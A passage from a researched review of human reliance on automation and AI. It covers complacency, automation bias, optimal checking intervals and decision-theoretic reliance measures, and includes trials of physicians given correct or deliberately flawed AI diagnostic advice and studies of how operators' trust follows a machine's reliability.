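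One common explanation for this asymmetry is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, but it fits badly here because every trial had a visible cue and ended with feedback on whether the student's answer was right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so when they lose trust, they first stop relying on the machine's silence. The cause remains unsettled. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) used a simulated drone collision-avoidance task to test whether salience or trust explains the asymmetry.

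The students also made poor use of the cues overall. A score called d′ measures how well someone separates targets from other cases, and it is 0 for guessing. In the groups with the better cues, students scored about 0.9 before they had cues, and 2.05 and 2.39 in the two blocks with them. They would have scored 3.03 if they had always repeated the cue's answer.

Bayes' theorem also gives the best way to combine a cue with what one sees. After a red cue that is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds of a target are 9 to 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a student should answer "target" unless the image favours "no target" by more than 9 to 1. A blurred image seen for two seconds is almost never that clear, so the best strategy was to follow such a cue nearly every time. According to the abstract of *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022),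 earlier research suggests that people move their threshold for answering "target" in the direction of the aid's advice, but not far enough.

### How often should an operator look?

Where silence is sometimes wrong, an operator has to look at the raw data from time to time, and each look takes attention from other work. Suppose a look costs c, faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, and each hour that a fault goes unnoticed costs k. If the operator looks every T hours, the looks cost c/T per hour. A fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, which adds λkT/2 per hour. The total is smallest when

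T = √(2c / λk).

A sensible operator takes longer to notice faults in a more reliable machine, because it needs checking less often. If each check costs 1 unit, an unnoticed fault costs 200 units an hour, and a fault occurs every 100 hours on average, the best interval between checks is one hour. An operator who follows this schedule perfectly will notice the average fault half an hour late. If the manufacturer improves the machine so that it fails once in 10,000 hours, the best interval grows to ten hours, and the average fault goes unnoticed for five.

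Complacency means monitoring a machine less than its failure rate and the stakes call for. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because an investigator would have to show that the operator checked the machine less often than was optimal. A count of missed failures in an experiment therefore cannot, by itself, distinguish neglectful operators from those who checked sensibly and still missed some. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki also object that the word blames the operator for what may be the fault of poor system design.

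By this standard the Royal Majesty's officers fell short because they checked the wrong instrument. Their hourly checks were frequent enough for a ship that was drifting slowly.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to apply the standard to a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks. The researchers applied it to data from an earlier experiment and found that people with constantly and highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, but became more efficient over time. They concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

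In that model the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but in the formula above it depends on the failure rate. The two use different cost functions, and an investigator's choice between them can affect whether they judge an operator complacent.

### Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

These rules describe the best an operator could do. To find out why real people fall short, researchers have often defined appropriate reliance as accepting a machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. In several experiments, people with an AI's help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet most of their errors came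 from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much under this definition.

The problem with the usual definition of over-reliance is that it depends on the outcome of each decision. The operator with the 80 per cent aid should always follow it, so she will accept 20 wrong answers in every 100. All 20 count as over-reliance under this definition, although she had no way to avoid them.

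Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right. They define the reliance level as the probability that someone goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own. They exclude cases where the answers agree because following the AI makes no difference there. People over-rely on the AI when their reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-rely when it is lower.

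Suppose a guard and a fence camera disagree about 100 objects, and either the guard or the camera is right each time. The camera is right in 54 of the 60 dry-weather cases but only 16 of the 40 wet-weather cases.

| How the guard decides | Cases in which she follows the camera | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the camera | 100 | 70 |
| Follows it in dry weather only | 60 | 78 |
| Follows it in dry weather and in half the wet cases | 80 | 74 |
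| Follows it in 80 cases picked at random | 80 | 62 |
| Follows it in 60 cases picked at random | 60 | 54 |

Always following the camera scores 70, which is better than always following the guard. Guo and colleagues call the better of these two scores the rational baseline. The rational benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score, 78, so combining guard and camera can add at most 8 points.

A guard who follows the camera in 80 randomly picked cases scores 62, which is 16 below the benchmark of 78. Guo and colleagues divide that shortfall by comparing the guard with an ideal decision-maker who must also follow the camera in 80 cases, but who chooses the best 80 and scores 74. The 4 points between 78 and 74 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the camera too often. The 12 points between 74 and 62 are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They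 divide both by the 8 points available, giving losses of 0.5 and 1.5.

The guard in the last row follows the camera exactly as often as she should, so her reliance loss is zero, but she has the worst score in the table. Measuring the losses in points also avoids the opposite mistake of worrying about a reliance level that doesn't lower the score. For example, if the guard and the camera were both guessing, every reliance level would give the same score.

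Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse three experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either did alone. Explaining the AI's answers didn't improve results further, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall was discrimination loss, which came from not knowing which answers to doubt, so trusting the AI less across the board would hardly have helped.

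Lai and Tan's experiment, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, was a poor test of teamwork because the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little by consulting them. People did best when they saw the AI's overall accuracy alongside its answer. Their reliance loss was similar to that of people who saw a heatmap explanation, but their discrimination loss was smaller. Guo and colleagues think the accuracy figure helped people tell which cases to leave to the AI. One overall figure cannot do that alone, but it could help someone whose own confidence varied from review to review.

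In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. With the AI's help, people predicted better than they did alone when they gave a probability, but about as well when they had to answer yes or no.

The method requires known payoffs and each person's own answer from before they saw the AI's. Benk and Sokol object that many real decisions lack known payoffs. The benchmark is also hard to estimate. When every question in an experiment is different, the data contain only one outcome for each combination of question and answers, so a calculation that takes the data at face value gives the ideal decision-maker perfect foresight. That makes the benchmark too high and can inflate the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used this version for their main results, but their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with similar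 cases grouped together, which if anything makes the benchmark too low.

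## What happens when operators trust a machine too much?

Operators who trust a machine too much make two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information. The Royal Majesty's officers made an error of omission when they took a silent alarm to mean that the ship was on course. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes an error of commission at the UK Post Office, where people believed a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it. As a result, 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement.

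Researchers call the tendencies behind these errors complacency and automation bias. Complacency is monitoring the machine too little. Automation bias is favouring the machine's output over other information, even when the other information is correct. Some researchers doubt that the two are separate, partly because either can lead to an error of omission.

### Why a steady machine is hard to watch

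Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of complacency in 1993. Their volunteers flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for faults and corrected them. The volunteers had to catch any faults it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was detecting substantially fewer of the automation's failures than the other group.

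The volunteers probably missed more failures with the constant machine because, unlike a machine that has recently failed more often than usual, it gave them no reason to look at it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the difference vanished when monitoring was their only task. They then detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They missed failures only when they also had to pay attention to steering and fuel.

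In the related experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, even the volunteers who did better missed nearly half the failures of a machine whose reliability stayed constant. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, though, some of these misses may not have been due to complacency.

### Students with an aid that was sometimes wrong

People miss things without automation too, so a fair test has to compare the same events with and without a machine. The psychologist Linda Skitka describes such an experiment in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. She published the experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999.

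Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

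The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but her averages imply 59.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

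The aid still helped overall. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that it announced correctly and about 6 fewer on the 12 that it got wrong, a net gain of 5. This total counts every event equally. If mistakes on the 12 faulty events had mattered twice as much as mistakes on the others, the aid would have done slightly more harm than good. If a machine's failures coincide with dangerous moments, it can improve an operator's average performance while making it worse at those moments.

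The students misused the aid even though, by the usual definition, they under-trusted it. They estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar margin. They all correctly recalled that the gauges and other indicators were accurate.

Differences between students are more informative. Those who gave higher estimates of how often the aid issued wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, with correlations of −0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions. (Skitka interprets these correlations the opposite way, but a higher score on this measure meant more estimated failures.) The strongest correlation, 0.66, was between commission errors and agreement that the aid let one off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. Students who agreed seem to have treated the job as the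 machine's, which is different from thinking the machine was accurate.

### Airline pilots and cues that weren't there

Students in a laboratory have little at stake and little practice, so their results might not have carried over to professionals. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported on pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, which have computer displays in place of most dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. When a false automated warning called for an engine shutdown, every pilot shut the engine down. Yet in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would respond to such a warning only by reducing the engine's power to idle.

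The researchers tried making some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In either group, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so it doesn't show that a sense of responsibility can be instilled.

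Pilots also tended to remember cues that had not been present. A pilot who expects a burning engine to produce certain readings may later recall having seen them. An investigator who relies on the crew's account could then wrongly conclude that the crew had cross-checked the warning.

### Not looking, or looking and disregarding

An operator could make a commission error by never looking at the gauge, or by looking at it and giving it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these causes by removing the need to look. Seventy students read that they were flying an airliner, that the computer reported a fire in engine 1, and that the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was.

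The average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). When one source was more reliable than the other, the great majority of students chose it. Another 69 students, given a similar story about an overheating car, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that people make these errors because they fail to check, and that they weigh the evidence sensibly once they have it.

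Her conclusion is plausible, but written stories are a weak test of it. A student who reads both reliabilities on a page and has nothing to operate is in a very different situation from a pilot with smoke in the cockpit. An average of zero can also mean that two biases cancel out, as Martin's day and night errors did, rather than that nobody is biased. In the aircraft story, students fell into two groups, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges by about the same amount.

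In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. When several tasks compete, operators give less attention to the one the machine is handling. If nothing goes wrong, they come to believe this is safe and give it even less attention, which some psychologists call learned carelessness. Inattention can also cause an operator to look straight at a reading that contradicts the machine without taking it in.

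This account fits the finding that people monitor well when they have only one task, and it allows for the pilots who recalled readings they never saw. Skitka's first experiment fits it less well. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they would probably have steered better than the unaided students, but they didn't, and they found the experiment just as hard. Either their spare attention went to something nobody measured, or some students stopped trying to watch the gauges.

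### What experience and training changed

Expertise reduces complacency a little. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying caught more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In a realistic 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they had worked without it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice does not remove complacency and that training does not easily overcome it.

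Skitka tested several remedies at once on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another that they had to. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

Explaining the errors to crews was the only remedy that measurably reduced commission errors, and no remedy reduced omission errors. Crews who had heard the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews with the ordinary training. Crews ordered to verify everything followed 3.31, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The "Verify" prompt and the presence of a second person had no measurable effect, although the co-pilot's job included monitoring.

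Timing may explain the difference. A wrong instruction gives the operator a specific moment at which to check, but when the machine misses an event, she has to keep looking without a prompt, and the effect of a lecture beforehand wears off. Even the best-trained crews followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

### More automation helps until it fails

Designers can automate more or less of a job. A medical system might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump itself. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

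The experiments measured very different things, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. A value of +1 means that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it worsened with every step. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over. Situation awareness, or knowing what is going on in the system, also fell as automation increased, with an average of −0.29. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect because a taller tree has farther to fall.

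The trade-off was much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation. They recommend that people keep some part in making and carrying out decisions where manual takeover is a serious concern.

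The figure of −0.90 deserves less weight than its size suggests. Only two of those six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey worked on both. Of the nine experiments behind the overall figure of −0.34, five showed a decline, three almost no relationship and one a modest improvement. Most of the volunteers were students. More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because the behaviour of such a system emerges from the whole.

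The meta-analysis does make it plausible that some of the harm has nothing to do with over-trust. Even an operator whose trust is perfectly calibrated will know less about a process she has not been running. She may notice the failure at once and still handle it badly, as Bainbridge warned.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

Language models give recommendations in fluent prose, often with reasons, and researchers have begun to test what doctors do when those recommendations are wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the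 researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations of which half contained errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. For the single most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 per cent, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points. The drop was probably about twice as large on the cases where the recommendation was wrong. Use of the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the physicians used it.

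According to the trial, wrong recommendations degrade performance by inducing automation bias. But the comparison group received correct advice, so even a physician who sensibly ignored a wrong recommendation would score lower than a colleague who was given the right answer. Part of the 14-point gap therefore comes from not receiving correct advice. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap was harm from the wrong advice.

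*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

The clearest way to count the harm is to record each doctor's answer before she sees the machine's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. She judged whether those sources supported the answer and could then change her own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

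Whether the physicians deferred to the AI depended heavily on the citations. The table shows the results for cases in which only the physician or only the AI was right at first.

| | AI right, physician wrong | AI wrong, physician right |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought a citation supported the AI | Took the AI's answer in 93 of 121 cases | Gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases |
| Physician thought no citation did | Took the AI's answer in 17 of 50 cases | Gave up the right answer in 2 of 25 cases |

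When the machine's evidence appeared to support its advice, physicians abandoned a correct answer about two times in three, compared with 2 in 25 when it did not. The first rate comes from only 23 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a half to four fifths, but even the low end is far above 2 in 25. The physicians checked the machine's evidence, as critics of automation bias recommend, and checking it misled them.

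Chanda and colleagues treat resistance to wrong advice as the safety question, and for a patient it may well be. But the physicians lost more correct answers by doubting the AI than by believing it. They rejected right advice 61 times and gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice. The published counts imply that the AI alone answered about 87.5 per cent of the questions correctly, so a physician who always deferred to it would have scored higher than the average physician who used her own judgement. Even where no citation seemed to support the AI, it was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in the table, so counting only the wrong advice physicians resisted makes their caution there look better than it was.

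However, these were multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, and the researchers used only those for which the system rated the evidence it found as sufficient. A physician treating a patient whose case is not in any benchmark would have better reason to stick to her own answer.

### Does knowing about AI protect people?

The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. The study had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the training helped, and it may even have made them more willing to use the tool. Kahn and colleagues cite behavioural research in which people who lack knowledge about a technology fear and reject it, while those with a little familiarity become overconfident in what it can do.

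Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found a similar curve in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024. Participants had to identify aircraft and could revise their answers after receiving advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to following its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected the results.

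If that pattern holds for doctors, a short course might move someone from avoiding a tool to over-using it. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in background, and those with long experience of AI probably differ from the rest in other ways too, so their curve can't show what 20 hours of teaching would do to a particular person.

### Where people rely too little

People working with a good machine often do worse than the machine does alone, which suggests that over-trust is not a general human tendency. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 50 physicians and found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. The physicians with access to GPT-4 may have distrusted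 it, or they may not have known how to question it well and so never received the advice it could have given.

*AI Consilium* describes two later trials in which physicians did better with AI. In one, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care, though they took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

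Individual physicians can trust a machine too much or too little. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that, in experiments on endocrinology cases, wrong suggestions swayed some physicians, while others failed to adopt correct ones. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) attributes much of physicians' scepticism to being unable to see how a language model gathered evidence for its conclusions. That agrees with the dermatology study, where apparent citation support raised the uptake of correct advice from 34 to 77 per cent, though unfortunately such reassurance also works when the advice is wrong.

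Over-trust was rare in one large trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI's help. Accuracy fell with AI in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6 per cent, and pathologists adopted the AI's mistake in only 12 of these. This was largely because the model was wrong just 120 times, but 12 out of 120 is still a low rate. Pathologists have the tissue in front of them and are trained to read it, whereas a physician answering a written question has only her own knowledge and whatever the AI cites.

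Whether operators rely on a machine too much or too little seems to depend on several features of the task. Over-reliance is most severe where the machine gives its answer first and the operator is busy with something else, as in the flight simulations. It shrinks, and can reverse, where people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Chanda and colleagues' physicians did so, and they rejected more than a third of the correct advice that would have fixed their mistakes. The kind of error the machine tends to make also matters. Dixon and colleagues' students kept checking the gauge and caught most of the missed faults when their alarm was prone to misses, but they were slow to act on genuine alarms when it was prone to false ones.

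The quality of the available check may matter most. A student who looked at Skitka's gauges would have known for certain that the aid was wrong, so her errors came from not looking. The dermatologists did check, but the citations they found seemed to confirm a wrong answer. A programmer reviewing AI-written code falls between these cases, since she can run the program but can't test every input. Error rates from medical trials may therefore be a poor guide to hers, and telling her to be more careful will do little good unless she has a check that can expose the mistake.

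## Does operators' trust follow a machine's reliability?

Operators generally trust a machine more the more reliable it is, and less after they see it fail. But trust doesn't follow reliability closely. Two people can see the same machine make the same mistake and lose different amounts of trust, and people who say they trust a machine don't always use it more than people who say they don't. When a machine almost never fails, most operators won't see a failure, so they can't learn from experience how rare failures are.

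### Asking people how much they trust a machine

Jian, Bisantz, Drury and Llinas published a widely cited trust questionnaire in 2000, in which respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7. Five statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that its actions will cause harm. The other seven include statements that the system is reliable, that it has integrity and that the respondent is familiar with it. Researchers can combine the answers into one score or score trust and distrust separately (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*).

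A score of 5 out of 7 does not mean that the respondent expects the machine to be right five times in seven. She may not see the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. Some of the statements, such as the one about familiarity, do not correspond to any success rate. Her rating may also reflect how serious a failure would be for her. Someone might reasonably give 7 to a spam filter that works 99 per cent of the time and 1 to a parachute that opens just as reliably.

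Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 participants each work with a decision aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. At the end, participants reported their trust on a slider from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", then filled in the Jian questionnaire and a shorter one by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

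| Aid's reliability | Slider | Jian questionnaire | Muir and Moray questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57 | 51 | 53 |
| 80% | 74 | 54 | 56 |
| 90% | 82 | 65 | 72 |

Trust rose with reliability on all three measures. But if the scores were percentages, people with the 80 per cent aid would be under-trusting it by 6 points on the slider and by 26 on the Jian questionnaire. The bigger rise in trust came between 70 and 80 per cent reliability on the slider, but between 80 and 90 on the questionnaires.

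A questionnaire can also mix several opinions together. Mezzacappa and colleagues gave soldiers a questionnaire about armed robots and drones. One group of items concerned whether the weapon worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. A single trust score would hide the fact that a soldier could think a weapon follows the mission plan exactly and is still a danger to his own side.

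A researcher can avoid both problems by asking people to estimate the machine's reliability itself, as Skitka did with her students.

Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated is no substitute for measuring the system's performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* says that calibration requires independent evidence of that performance. The researchers had none, so they recorded users' own judgement of whether their trust matched the system. Martin, the guard who trusts his camera equally by day and by night, would presumably have said that his trust matched the camera.

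### Watching what people do

Researchers can instead record behaviour. Ranes and colleagues list five measures that suit aviation: how often an operator follows the machine's recommendations, how often she hands it a task she could do herself, how often she overrides it, whether she leaves it alone even when it is wrong, and how quickly she responds to its prompts. A computer can log all of these without interrupting her.

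Behavioural measures use natural units, such as minutes or decisions, but they record reliance rather than trust. Researchers therefore often collect trust ratings as well, and the two don't always agree.

### Trust in a simulated milk plant

Much of the early evidence comes from a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, where volunteers could run pumps by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Muir and Moray (1996) report two such experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II*. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Volunteers used the controllers they trusted and watched them less, and they ran the plant by hand when they distrusted the controllers.

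Any sign of incompetence in the machine significantly reduced operators' trust, even when it did not affect the plant's overall performance. In that sense, trust followed the machine's visible behaviour more closely than its usefulness.

In Lee and Moray's 1992 study, as Yang and colleagues describe it, volunteers completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Trust had been climbing slowly, but it dropped sharply when a pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40. Lee and Moray then modelled each rating as a function of the previous rating, the plant's output and whether there was a fault. Because an operator's trust depends partly on her earlier trust, it can lag behind a change in the machine's reliability.

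Trust could also recover while a fault continued. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) reports that trust in that experiment was lowest when the fault first appeared and then partly recovered. Operators may have learned what the fault did and how to work around it. A predictable fault is easier to handle than a new one, as with the guard who knows that her camera's labels are swapped.

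In Lee and Moray's 1994 research, operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual skill, and manual control when they trusted it less. Comparing the two trust ratings partly avoids the problem of interpreting a rating, because the same person gives both, and someone who scores generously will probably do so on both.

A more recent face-matching experiment gives this idea modest support. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, researchers subtracted people's self-confidence from their trust in a simulated face-recognition system. The higher the result, the more people tended to improve with the system's help (a correlation of 0.32). But even those who trusted the system did worse with its help than the system did alone, which was 95 per cent accurate, so they still overrode it too often or on the wrong faces.

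Yang and colleagues object to treating trust and self-confidence as independent. In their experiment, how much people's trust in the aid changed depended on whether they had been right without it. An operator who finds she is bad at a task may therefore lose confidence in herself and gain trust in the machine at the same time.

### What has and hasn't replicated

Muir and Moray also tested Muir's theory that people base their trust in a machine first on its predictability, later on its dependability and eventually on faith that it will cope with new situations. The experiment suggested the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start. Other researchers have cited this result widely.

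Jieun Lee reprogrammed the plant and repeated the study with 12 male students. Dependability was generally the best predictor, from first use onwards. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the published version of this work as a failed replication. Lee was also among the researchers who tried again in Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*

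The failure mostly concerns the order in which the components of trust matter. Lee did confirm that trust grows with use and can recover after a fault if the machine then works properly. She also found that faults had a fairly small effect on trust in the milk plant, which weakens the claim that any visible flaw seriously damages trust, at least for people who have grown up with automation. Her volunteers used the automatic controllers more than the original volunteers had, which she attributes to the decades between the studies.

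### How one success or failure changes trust

Yang and colleagues measured trust in an automated aid after every use. Participants studied 150 pictures, then did 40 trials in which they identified which of two pictures they had seen. On each trial they chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and adjusted a slider to show how much they trusted the aid. They knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was right.

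The average changes depended on who had been right.

| Person's first choice | Aid | Person's final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One failure cost about as much trust as three successes gained. This looks like a prejudice against machines, but a perfectly sensible person would show it too. Suppose that trust, T, is an estimate of how often the machine is right, and that after each use a person moves it a fraction a of the way towards what just happened, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Then

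after a success, T rises by a(1 − T);

after a failure, T falls by aT.

If the machine's true reliability is p, trust T changes by a(p − T) on average, so it rises when it is below p, falls when it is above, and settles around p. A failure lowers trust four times as much as a success raises it when T is 0.8, and nine times as much when T is 0.9, because the failure is more surprising. Calibrated trust in a machine that is usually right therefore requires losing more trust after a failure than one gains after a success.

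The averages in the table fit this rule quite well. With a typical gain of 1.5 points and a typical loss of 4.3, the rule implies an average trust of about 74, and the three groups averaged 71 at the end. But the rule also implies larger gains and smaller losses for people with the 70 per cent aid than for people with the 90 per cent aid, and Yang and colleagues found no significant difference.

Some other trust changes in the table are harder to justify. When a participant's first choice was right and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if she switched to the wrong answer and by 3.7 if she didn't, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, judging a decision by how things turned out. The difference may be partly reasonable, because a participant who kept her answer had presumably already suspected the aid, so its mistake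 surprised her less.

Trust also rose more when the aid corrected a participant than when it agreed with her. Both successes are equally good evidence of the aid's accuracy, but only the correction helped her. The difference makes some sense if trust means expecting a machine to help achieve one's goals. As a result, though, a highly skilled operator may trust a reliable machine less than a novice would.

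Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust machines. Their scores made no significant difference to how far their trust moved after a success or failure, but with the same aid, someone who scored 10 points higher finished with about 4.5 points more trust. By the rule above, 40 trials would remove about nine tenths of any initial difference in trust, so a higher starting point could explain this gap only if people learn more slowly than their trial-by-trial changes suggest. The other possibility is that some people give high ratings to everything.

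Other evidence suggests that people's disposition can affect how their trust changes. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, cite research in which people who expected the most from automation lost the most trust when it failed.

### When one fault lowers trust in other parts

In Muir and Moray's milk plant, when one function of an automatic component worked badly, volunteers also trusted the component's other function less. Their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems.

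This rule of thumb is reasonable if functions in the same component are likely to share a cause of failure, but the boundaries of a component are not always visible. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver and the autopilot were separate machines from different manufacturers. An officer who noticed a fault in the receiver and followed the volunteers' rule would have gone on trusting the autopilot's map, which took its positions from that receiver. The rule also leads operators to distrust too much when two functions share a casing and nothing else.

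Visible mistakes can cause under-trust even without spreading. Balfe and colleagues note in their review that small errors may greatly reduce trust, while operators become less sensitive as errors grow. Operators could therefore trust a machine with frequent, trivial and obvious faults less than one with rare, serious and hidden faults. The students in Skitka's study, who had seen their aid fail, also underestimated it.

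A machine's early mistakes may be especially damaging to operators' trust. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people sorting simulated security alerts with an AI's help. Some came to accept nearly everything it recommended. Others, who had received misleading recommendations early on, kept checking and overriding it even after it improved.

This is weak evidence. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, and it says that all of them saw the same alerts in the same order. If so, everyone saw the same early errors, and the difference between the two groups must have come from how people reacted or from what they were like beforehand. The study does show that a run of good performance doesn't necessarily restore the trust of someone who has started double-checking everything. Driving-simulator studies in Jieun Lee's review are more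 encouraging, since drivers' trust recovered fully after a fault when the car then drove without errors.

### Do people use the machines they say they trust?

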